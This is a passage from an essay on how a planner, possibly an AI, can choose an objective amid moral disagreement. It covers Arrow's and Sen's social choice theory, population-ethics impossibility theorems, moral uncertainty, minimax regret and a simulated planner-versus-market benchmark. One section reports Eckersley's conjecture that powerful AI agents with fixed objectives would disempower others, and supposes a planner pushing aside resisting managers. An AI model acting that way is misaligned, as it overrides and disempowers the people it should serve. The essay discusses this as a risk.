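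Realists can answer that self-interest and unnoticed factual mistakes explain much of the disagreement, and that people agree on far more than they realise. For example, hardly anyone thinks a planner should count pain as a benefit. The argument from disagreement also threatens anti-realism, because philosophers disagree about moral realism too. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. If lasting disagreement showed that a question had no true answer, there would be no truth about whether moral realism is correct, and so anti-realism could not be true either.

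Persistent disagreement among careful and well-informed people supports the view that nobody knows the correct objective more strongly than the view that none exists. Someone who would value a life at $9 million has a reason to be less sure on finding that equally thoughtful people would value it at $3 million.

The dispute affects policy less than people tend to expect. On the anti-realist view, "follow the vote" is itself an objective and no more correct than the others. The lack of a correct objective is therefore not a reason for a planner to follow a vote, although some anti-realists infer that it is. An anti-realist can still support democracy, oppose a cruel plan, and show a planner's designer that two of his commitments conflict, without appealing to any fact about value that is independent of people's attitudes.

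### Several permissible objectives

Pluralists think that several objectives may be permissible while many others are plainly wrong. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two parties negotiate through AI systems. They can choose a deal worth 4 to the first party and 1 to the second, choose a deal worth 2 to each, or toss a coin to decide.

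| | First party | Second party | Total | Lower value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second deal | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss, on average | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The first deal has the highest utilitarian total, the second is best under maximin, and the coin toss has the highest product, which economists call Nash welfare. Stastny and colleagues think a reasonable principle supports each choice, so two well-designed systems could fail to agree.

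They contrast this with a choice between one deal that gives the two parties 15 and 10 and another that gives them 1 and 11. Both deals are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither party can gain from a switch without the other losing. But an objective that ignores who gets which amount must treat 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, and both parties do better with 15 and 10 than with 11 and 1. Every impartial objective that counts a gain to everyone as an improvement therefore favours the first deal.

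The argument depends on impartiality, which is a value judgement. The second party could reject it and claim to matter more. Still, far more people accept impartiality than accept any particular prioritarian curve, so a planner can rule out many objectives without identifying the best one. A pluralist can even be a realist and hold that two objectives are in fact permissible and a third is not. "No objective is correct" could therefore mean that no single objective is better than all the others or, more strongly, that a planner which counted pain as a benefit would not be mistaken.

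Pluralists still have to judge which objectives are permissible. Someone who thinks all lives should count equally may consider it unjust for a planner to favour the young, while someone else may consider this one of several acceptable choices.

### Arrow's theorem

A planner might try to avoid choosing an objective by building one from people's preferences. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cal rank three projects.

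| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic | Railway | Park |
| Bo | Railway | Park | Clinic |
| Cal | Park | Clinic | Railway |

Ann and Cal prefer the clinic to the railway, Ann and Bo prefer the railway to the park, and Bo and Cal prefer the park to the clinic. A planner that always switched to whatever the majority preferred would cycle through the three projects without ever settling on one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

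In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking.

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** the result ranks the options from best to worse, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle.
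- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails to produce an ordering in the example. Giving points for each position avoids circles but violates independence. Suppose three voters rank four options, with four points for first place, down to one for last. The first voter ranks them A, B, C, D, while the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

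Some rules work if people's preferences are not too varied, as when the five jurors voted on the weight on a life.

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and people can reject them. His theorem also applies only to rules that use people's rankings and nothing else, so it gives no reason to doubt an objective that a philosopher defends on other grounds.

The same circle can arise within a planner's objective if output, health and equality replace Ann, Bo and Cal and the planner prefers whichever project wins on two of the three criteria. But the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral values in this way. A voting rule must work for every possible set of rankings, since a voter might have had any ranking. Equality can rank the clinic and the railway in only one way, so a rule for combining moral values does not have to work for every possible set.

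### Sen and the choice of information

Preference rankings leave out a lot. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and a planner could take some of Peter's money and give it to Paul. Paul favors this and Peter opposes it, and neither preference would change if Peter were poor and Paul rich. A planner with only their rankings could not tell whether it was taking from the rich or from the poor.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains how more information removes Arrow's impossibility. Suppose the planner can measure on a common scale how well off each person would be. The following figures fit the three rankings that produced the circle.

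| Project | Ann | Bo | Cal | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | 4 |
| Railway | 5 | 13 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Park | 2 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 2 |

Ranking by the total puts the railway first and maximin puts the clinic first, but neither rule produces a circular ranking. Maximin requires only comparisons of who is worse off than whom, and Sen reports that even these limited comparisons are enough to escape the impossibility result. Knowing how strongly each person feels does not help without a way to compare those strengths between people, which Harsanyi's theorem did not supply either.

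Exact comparisons are often unnecessary. Sen thinks people can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without putting an exact figure on anyone's feelings.

The planner still has to decide what to compare. Sen warns that people who have long been poor or oppressed may adjust their hopes and learn to take pleasure in small things. In Bengal in 1944, after a famine, widows hardly ever reported poor health, while widowers often did. Within India, people in the states with the worst health care tended to report the least illness, and people in Kerala, where care was good, reported the most. A planner that relied on reported illness would send extra doctors to Kerala rather than to the states with the worst care.

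Sen prefers to compare people's capabilities, their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. John Rawls compared resources that are useful for almost any purpose, such as income. Data can show how much income or education people have, but choosing between these measures means deciding which kind of disadvantage matters. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) finds that even with good comparisons between people, any workable rule must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

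Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use this theory to define an aligned AI government. Its objective at any moment is

W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) ÷ n)^(1/q)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the well-being levels of n people, and q sets how much weight W gives to the worst off. When q is 1, W is the average. As q falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the well-being of the worst-off person. Assumptions about what the planner can measure and compare limit which values of q it may use.

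For Ann, Bo and Cal, the railway scores 7.0 and the clinic 6.3 when q is 1. In the limit as q approaches 0, the clinic scores 6.0 and the railway 5.8. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that, with a sufficiently accurate model of society, a planner can come as close as required to the highest achievable W. This guarantee would be valuable, but it applies only to the chosen q. A planner could meet it with q at 1 and still do badly by the standard of someone who cares most about the worst off.

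Sen does not think impossibility results make the subject hopeless. Theorists single out a rule by adding conditions until only one rule satisfies them all, and one more condition would leave none. A unique objective therefore always lies close to an impossibility. Deriving an objective from a list of conditions shifts the argument to those conditions, which is useful because people may find them easier to judge than a finished formula.

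### Populations of different sizes

So far, the number of people has been assumed to be the same under every plan. But housing, child benefits and climate policy all affect how many people will exist, and then even the choice between a total and an average in the objective matters a great deal.

A planner that maximises total well-being would choose a large enough population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average well-being avoids it but has other problems. If 1,000 people each have a well-being of 100, adding another 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95. Adding ten people whose lives are torture, at −100, lowers it only to about 98, so a planner that maximises the average would add the ten rather than the 1,000.

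Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, showed that this difficulty is general. Any theory that ranks populations by well-being alone and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. He has since proved several similar theorems, including a simple one about four populations.

| | People | Well-being of each | Total |
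|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| Q | 1 million | 101 | |
| | and 99 million | 1 | 200 million |
| R | 100 million | 2 | 200 million |
| S | 100 million | 3 | 300 million |

1. Q is at least as good as P. The original million are better off, and the additional people have lives worth living.
2. R is at least as good as Q. It has the same total and perfect equality.
3. S is better than R, because everyone is better off.
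4. P is at least as good as S. Excellent lives for a million people are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the fourth. The particular numbers are not essential, because the second step requires only enough additional people to make equality at a low level at least as good as the unequal population.

Maximising the total means rejecting the fourth step, and maximising the average means rejecting the first, since the average falls from 100 to 2. Someone who thinks that excellent lives contain goods that no amount of small pleasures can outweigh may reject the second, but must then accept great inequality. Because some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, replaced the condition that rules it out with a weaker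 one and still reached a contradiction. He concludes that a satisfactory population ethics may not exist.

But a contradiction between four judgements shows only that they cannot all be true. In *Population paradoxes without transitivity*, Arrhenius himself describes such theorems as showing that people's considered beliefs are inconsistent. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1901, when Bertrand Russell found that their natural assumptions about sets led to a contradiction, and they responded by replacing an assumption and continuing to use sets.

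A realist can say that one of the four steps is false and that people have yet to find out which. This is plausible, because nobody can imagine 100 million lives, and intuitions about such numbers may be unreliable. An anti-realist will say that intuitions developed for small groups and conflict when people apply them to whole populations, and that there is no fact about which intuition is correct. The theorem is equally compatible with both explanations, but it supports the more modest claim that reasonable people may never agree, since each can avoid the contradiction by giving up a different step.

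### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Even if one of the four steps is false, a planner may have to act before anyone knows which. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that it would be irresponsible to build a high-stakes AI system that simply rejects one of them. Learning from people does not solve the problem, because the same supervisor may approve all four steps when asked about each separately. A system that turned those answers into a complete ranking would have to override at least one answer.

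Eckersley wants such systems to hold uncertain objectives. The planner could leave some pairs of options unranked, such as the valley and the dam that motivated the small-improvement argument. He proves that it must leave at least two steps of the circle undecided. If it accepted the first three steps and left only the comparison between P and S undecided, those three steps would imply that S is better than P.

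The planner could also give a probability to each possible ranking. Every ranking violates at least one of the four steps, so the steps' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one step therefore has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. With ten steps in the circle, this minimum would be 10 per cent.

An uncertain planner still needs a rule for acting. Eckersley suggests that it could choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He accepts that asking for help, waiting and choosing at random all have drawbacks. If the planner waits while people die of a treatable disease, the delay has the same effect as deciding not to treat them.

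He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, because others might interfere. He expects agents with uncertain objectives to leave others alone unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This resembles Russell's reason for making a machine unsure of human preferences.

Eckersley has not proved either conjecture, and the second seems too hopeful. A planner might be unsure whether to maximise output, health or equality, but controlling the steel industry could help with all three. If the industry's managers resisted, they would threaten a wide range of objectives, so the planner could push them aside even if the conjecture is true as he states it.

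### Acting under moral uncertainty

A more precise method is for an uncertain planner to give each moral theory a credence, or probability of being correct. It then chooses the plan with the highest average score across the theories, weighted by those credences.

This works well when theories differ on a single point. Suppose a planner is unsure whether to count the four people across the border whom the safety programme would save, and assigns 50 per cent credence to each answer. The four then count as two, L is 8, and the programme breaks even at $7.5 million per death prevented.

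The method has a problem when theories have no common unit. Suppose the planner gives 50 per cent credence to a theory that values a life at $4 million and 50 per cent to one that values it at $9 million. It can average the theories' scores in dollars or in deaths prevented.

| Unit | Safety programme | Investment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of dollars | (40 + 90) ÷ 2 = 65 | 60 | Safety |
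| Deaths prevented | 10 | (15 + 6.7) ÷ 2 = 10.8 | Investment |

Both rows use the same theories and credences. Using dollars assumes that the theories agree on how much a dollar of output matters and disagree on how much a life matters, while using deaths assumes that they agree on lives and disagree on output. Neither theory determines which assumption is right, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks plans. Comparing Ann's utility with Bo's raises the same problem.

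One proposed solution is to rescale each theory so that its best available plan scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The safety programme and the investment then tie. But if the planner adds a third option that would waste $60 million, the safety programme averages 0.92 and the investment 0.90. If the third option would instead cause ten deaths and produce nothing, the investment leads by 0.92 to 0.90. No sensible planner would choose either extra option, but adding one determines which of the original two scores higher. Arrow's independence condition was meant to exclude this kind of result.

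A theory with very large stakes can also determine a planner's choice even when the planner gives it little credence. A planner might give 99 per cent credence to maximising average well-being and 1 per cent to maximising the total. If the world has 8 billion people with an average well-being of 10, the planner could scale both theories to score it at 80 billion. A future with 8 trillion people and an average well-being of 1 would then score 8 billion on the average theory and 8 trillion on the total theory. That future's expected score is about 88 billion, so the planner prefers it to the present world, despite being almost certain that this is a mistake.

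Eckersley notes that other ways of combining theories have their own version of this exchange-rate problem. In a moral "parliament", for example, theories get votes in proportion to their credence, but somebody has to decide how they may bargain and how much weight each theory gives to an issue. Theories with absolute prohibitions are even harder to include. If the planner scores a violated right as minus infinity, the slightest credence in the theory outweighs everything else. If it uses a large finite penalty, it will accept a violation when the benefit is large enough, which the theory forbids.

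Weighing the theories, using an exchange rate that people can inspect, seems better than following only the most credible one. A planner that did the latter would accept a result that is terrible according to a theory with 49 per cent credence for a tiny gain according to one with 51 per cent. The exchange rate is a value judgement of the same kind as w.

Someone also has to choose the credences. For a realist, they measure how likely each theory is to be true, so a designer who chooses them carelessly can be wrong. An anti-realist cannot use them that way, but could treat them as the chance that a person would accept each theory after more thought. Two designers might then accurately give different credences to the same theory, and their planners would choose different plans.

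## How far a plan depends on the disputed weights

A planner may not need the right weight on a life, even if nobody can establish what it is. The five jurors described earlier favoured weights of $3 million, $5 million, $8 million, $12 million and $20 million. They need to resolve this disagreement only if their weights lead to different plans.

Suppose the jurors can spend one budget in five ways. The table shows how much each plan adds to output (Y), how many deaths it prevents (L), and its score, Y + wL, at each juror's weight (w). Dollar figures are in millions, and the highest score in each column is in bold.

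| Plan | Output | Deaths prevented | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 8 | w = 12 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 120 | 0 | **120** | **120** | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Railway | 90 | 5 | 105 | 115 | **130** | 150 | 190 |
| Canal | 80 | 4 | 92 | 100 | 112 | 128 | 160 |
| Bypass | 60 | 7 | 81 | 95 | 116 | 144 | 200 |
| Hospitals | 20 | 12 | 56 | 80 | 116 | **164** | **260** |

Two jurors would build the factories, one the railway and two the hospitals, so the choice of plan depends on the weights. But the size of a disagreement about the weights is a poor guide to whether it changes the plan. The jurors at $5 million and $8 million choose different plans, while those at $12 million and $20 million choose the same one despite being much further apart.

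### Dominance

The jurors can discard the canal without discussing weights, because the railway adds more output and prevents more deaths. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. RAND's analysts used the same test when they excluded bomber fleets that were more expensive and led to more deaths than another fleet. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus among decision theorists that people should not choose a dominated option. He says the hard part is choosing among the plans that remain.

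Dominance still depends on which components the planner lists. If the railway would demolish 200 homes and the canal none, the railway would no longer dominate the canal once the planner listed demolished homes.

A planner can also apply the test to weightings, discarding any plan that another plan beats at every admitted weight. If the jury admitted only $3 million and $5 million, the factories would dominate, so the planner would discard every other plan. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe the same danger with uncertain facts. A planner wrongly discards actions if its list of possibilities is too short, and wrongly keeps them if the list is too long.

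### Switching values

The factories are best if a life counts for less than $6 million, the railway between $6 million and $10 million, and the hospitals above that. These thresholds are break-even weights, like the $6 million at which the safety programme became better than the investment. British officials call such a threshold a switching value and usually calculate it for a cost or some other factual input. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) uses an invented project with an initial cost of £2 million. The project stops being worthwhile if that cost reaches £2.58 million, an overrun of 29 per cent.

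The same method works for a value that nobody has priced. The Treasury's project has a net benefit of £581,000. If it would also spoil a view, officials only need to decide whether the view is worth more than £581,000, which is much easier than pricing it. HM Treasury warns that its summary figures leave out effects that officials cannot express in money, and tells them to consider those too.

A switching value depends on everything the planner holds fixed while it varies one number. Suppose all the income from the factories would go to poor families, and the jurors decide this income should count double. The factories then score 240 and remain the best plan until the weight on a life reaches about $18.3 million. Four of the five jurors would now choose the factories, although none has changed their mind about the value of a life.

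### Minimax regret

A planner may have to act before the jurors agree on which side of a threshold the weight lies. It can then try to avoid a plan that any of them would consider a very bad mistake. The regret of a plan at a given weight is how far it falls short of the best plan at that weight:

regret = highest score at that weight − this plan's score at that weight

The minimax regret rule chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

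| Plan | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 8 | w = 12 | w = 20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 0 | 0 | 10 | 44 | 140 | 140 |
| Railway | 15 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 70 | 70 |
| Bypass | 39 | 25 | 14 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Hospitals | 64 | 40 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The rule picks the bypass, which is not the best plan at any weight. That may be a sensible compromise, since every other plan falls further short of the best plan at some weight than the bypass does at any. Maximin, which chooses the plan with the highest worst score, would pick the factories. This would be less of a compromise, because every other plan has its lowest score at $3 million, so the planner would in effect adopt the lowest weight on the list.

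Minimax regret is very sensitive to the most extreme weights. Without the juror at $20 million, the railway's largest regret falls to 15 and the rule picks the railway. That juror could also get the hospitals, her favourite, by claiming $21 million, which raises the bypass's largest regret to 65. When the jurors voted and the middle figure won, nobody at either end could gain by exaggerating.

Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1, rather than fully including or excluding it, and multiplying its regrets by that number. They developed the method for uncertain facts, but a planner could use it for weights too. If the $20 million weight has a membership of 0.5, the railway's largest regret is 35 and the bypass's is 39, so the planner would choose the railway. Somebody has to choose the 0.5, and Dominitz and Manski say they don't yet know whether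 real decision makers would find such numbers useful.

The result also depends on which other plans are available. If the hospitals cannot be built, the largest regret falls to 15 for the railway and 39 for the bypass. The planner then switches from the bypass to the railway, although it had not chosen the hospitals in the first place.

Finally, the planner has to choose a unit for regret. The table uses dollars. If the planner divides each column by its weight to measure regret in deaths, the railway's largest regret is 5 deaths and the bypass's is 13, so the planner chooses the railway again. A planner that uses minimax regret doesn't have to assign a probability to each moral theory, but it still needs an exchange rate between them.

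### Setting limits before optimising

The jurors could instead agree on a minimum number of deaths to prevent and then choose the plan that meets it with the most output. With a minimum of five, they would build the railway. With a minimum of six, they would build the bypass, which adds $30 million less output. They wouldn't have to name a weight, but their choice between five and six would determine the plan just as a weight would. They must also decide which values to protect with a minimum, as defenders of rights do when they treat a right as a constraint.

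In Kantorovich's linear problems, a planner could always find a weight that had the same effect as a limit. It cannot do so here, because the plans are indivisible. A limit of six deaths leads to the bypass, but no value of w does, because the railway beats the bypass at every weight below $15 million and the hospitals beat it at every weight above $8 million.

Governments routinely set a spending limit first. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines value for money as how far a proposal optimises social value within a constrained budget, and social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. Officials who follow it have therefore settled whose welfare counts before they compare plans.

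### When the facts are uncertain too

Manski studies planners who, unlike the jurors, do not know exactly what each plan would do and cannot find out just by collecting more data. For example, if a medical trial loses track of 20 per cent of its patients and 60 per cent of the others survive, the true survival rate could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if all the missing patients died, to 68 per cent, if they all lived. A trial ten times as large that lost the same share of patients would leave the same range. Economists call this partial identification. Researchers often report a single figure instead by assuming that the missing patients did as well as the rest. Manski calls exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude".

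Suppose gaps of this kind mean the safety programme could prevent between 6 and 14 deaths, and people disagree about whether to value a life at $4 million or $9 million. The investment still yields $60 million.

| Deaths prevented | Weight on a life | Safety programme | Investment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $4 million | 24 | 60 | Investment, by 36 |
| 14 | $4 million | 56 | 60 | Investment, by 4 |
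| 6 | $9 million | 54 | 60 | Investment, by 6 |
| 14 | $9 million | 126 | 60 | Safety, by 66 |

Because the score multiplies deaths by the weight, resolving one uncertainty can make the other irrelevant. If a better study showed that the programme would prevent only 6 deaths, both sides of the moral dispute would choose the investment. If everyone accepted a weight of $4 million, no result in the range could justify the programme, so the planner could save the cost of the study.

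If neither can be resolved in time, minimax regret favours the safety programme. Its largest regret is $36 million, compared with $66 million for the investment, although the investment is better in three of the four rows. Manski shows that, under this rule, a planner that can divide its budget should do so. If benefits are proportional to spending, it would put about 65 per cent into safety, reducing the largest regret to about $23 million. He calls a choice made this way "reasonable" rather than optimal, because nobody can show that it is best while the facts are unresolved.

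Manski prefers that society specify the social welfare function and researchers list the possible facts. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar separation, assuming that the planner knows each policy's welfare weight but not its benefits. This separation works well once a legislature has chosen a weight, but it doesn't help the planner while the legislature is still debating it.

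In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) put both kinds of uncertainty into one calculation by combining six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent. The discount rate mixes facts and values. They worked out the best path for cutting emissions under each of the 42 combinations, and added a policy of doing nothing. Then they calculated, for each combination, how much each of the 43 policies would lose if that combination were right.

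Minimax regret gave a discount rate of about 2 per cent and, for most of the cost and damage figures tested, kept warming below 2°C above the level of 1900–10. The low rate probably results partly from the choice of unit. A permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth $100 billion today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only about $14 billion at 7 per cent. Mistakes about the distant future therefore produce much larger regrets at low rates, and the rule minimises the largest regret. Someone who thinks 5 per cent is correct could fairly complain that the method was biased towards lower rates before any climate modelling was done.

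A later study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), calculates regret for 100 policies in each of 100 possible states of the world. An AI planner could do this for far more policies and states, but somebody would still have to decide which ones to include.

### A planner against simulated markets

A planner with many disputed weights can also draw them at random and count how often each option ranks first. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, used this method to compare a computational planner with two simulated markets. Each simulated economy had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner had imperfect information about demand, solved x = Ax + d to find how much each sector should produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the markets, firms and prices adjusted over ten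 rounds. The better market smoothed prices more and had larger reserves.

A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss:

- unmet demand for essential goods, and unmet demand overall
- inequality between groups
- poor quality
- corruption
- rights violations
- failures of logistics
- missed innovation
- environmental damage
- unstable prices
- administrative cost.

It combined them using 25 randomly drawn sets of weights. Across ten training economies, the planner's average loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.2679 for the better market system. The planner also had the lower loss under every set of weights, both in those economies and in five further ones. In a search for conditions under which the planner would do worse than the market, the closest result had the planner's loss about 4 per cent below the market's under the least favourable weights.

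Fernández Salguero argues that the simulation's design favoured the planner, and he does not regard the one-sided result as evidence that planning works better in practice. If he is right, the result gives little reason to treat the disputed weights as irrelevant. The planner used the network that shows which industries supply which others, while the simulated firms never had to buy inputs through it. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy about 40 per cent of sectors had no firm, and none could enter. It also counted the planner's total output as available to consumers, including goods that other industries would use up, such as steel for making tractors.

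The scoring also favoured the planner, because the simulation fixed the planner's rights violations at zero no matter what the planner did. The planner also had a rule giving priority to essential goods, which closely matched one of the losses in the score, and market firms had no equivalent. In a simulated fuel crisis, about 8 per cent of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 67 per cent under the better market. Fernández Salguero attributes the difference to the priority rule, which a market economy could imitate with public reserves or rationing.

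### What varying the weights cannot repair

The planner's loss on rights is scored as zero, so no weight can correct it. Raising the weight on rights lowers the planner's total loss, because the weights must add up to 1. If it rises from 0.12 to 0.5 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the total loss falls by 43 per cent. The benchmark deliberately raised low weights on rights, presumably to take rights seriously, and this improved the planner's score. Changing the weights also can't reveal a component that is missing from the objective. If the jurors' railway would destroy a wetland that the objective leaves out, they could try every possible weight on a life without discovering the damage.

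A badly scaled component is different, because an extreme weight could in principle correct it. Suppose the planner leaves 10 per cent of demand unmet and the market 70 per cent, while their scores for environmental damage are 0.03 and 0.01. The planner does three times as much damage, but the market wins only if the environment gets more than about 97 per cent of the weight. Multiplying both environmental scores by 30 lowers that threshold to 50 per cent. If the environment's weight is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the market's share of wins rises from about 3 per cent to 50 per cent, although neither economy has changed.

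Fernández Salguero accepts that his eleven components have arbitrary scales and that random weights do not solve the problem. The random draws also rarely represent people who care mainly about one component. If every combination of weights is equally likely, the chance that a given component gets more than half the total weight is about 1 in 1,000, so probably none of the 25 draws reflects the priorities of someone who puts inequality far above everything else.

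He suggests mapping exactly which weights favour each system, which is feasible because the total loss is a weighted sum. He would also report dominance and minimax regret, and reject outcomes that violate basic rights before comparing the rest. These changes would make the comparison much more informative about disagreements over weights. But the current simulation gives the planner no way to violate rights, for example by rationing food unfairly or forcing people to work, so the planner would pass every rights test unless the simulation were rewritten.
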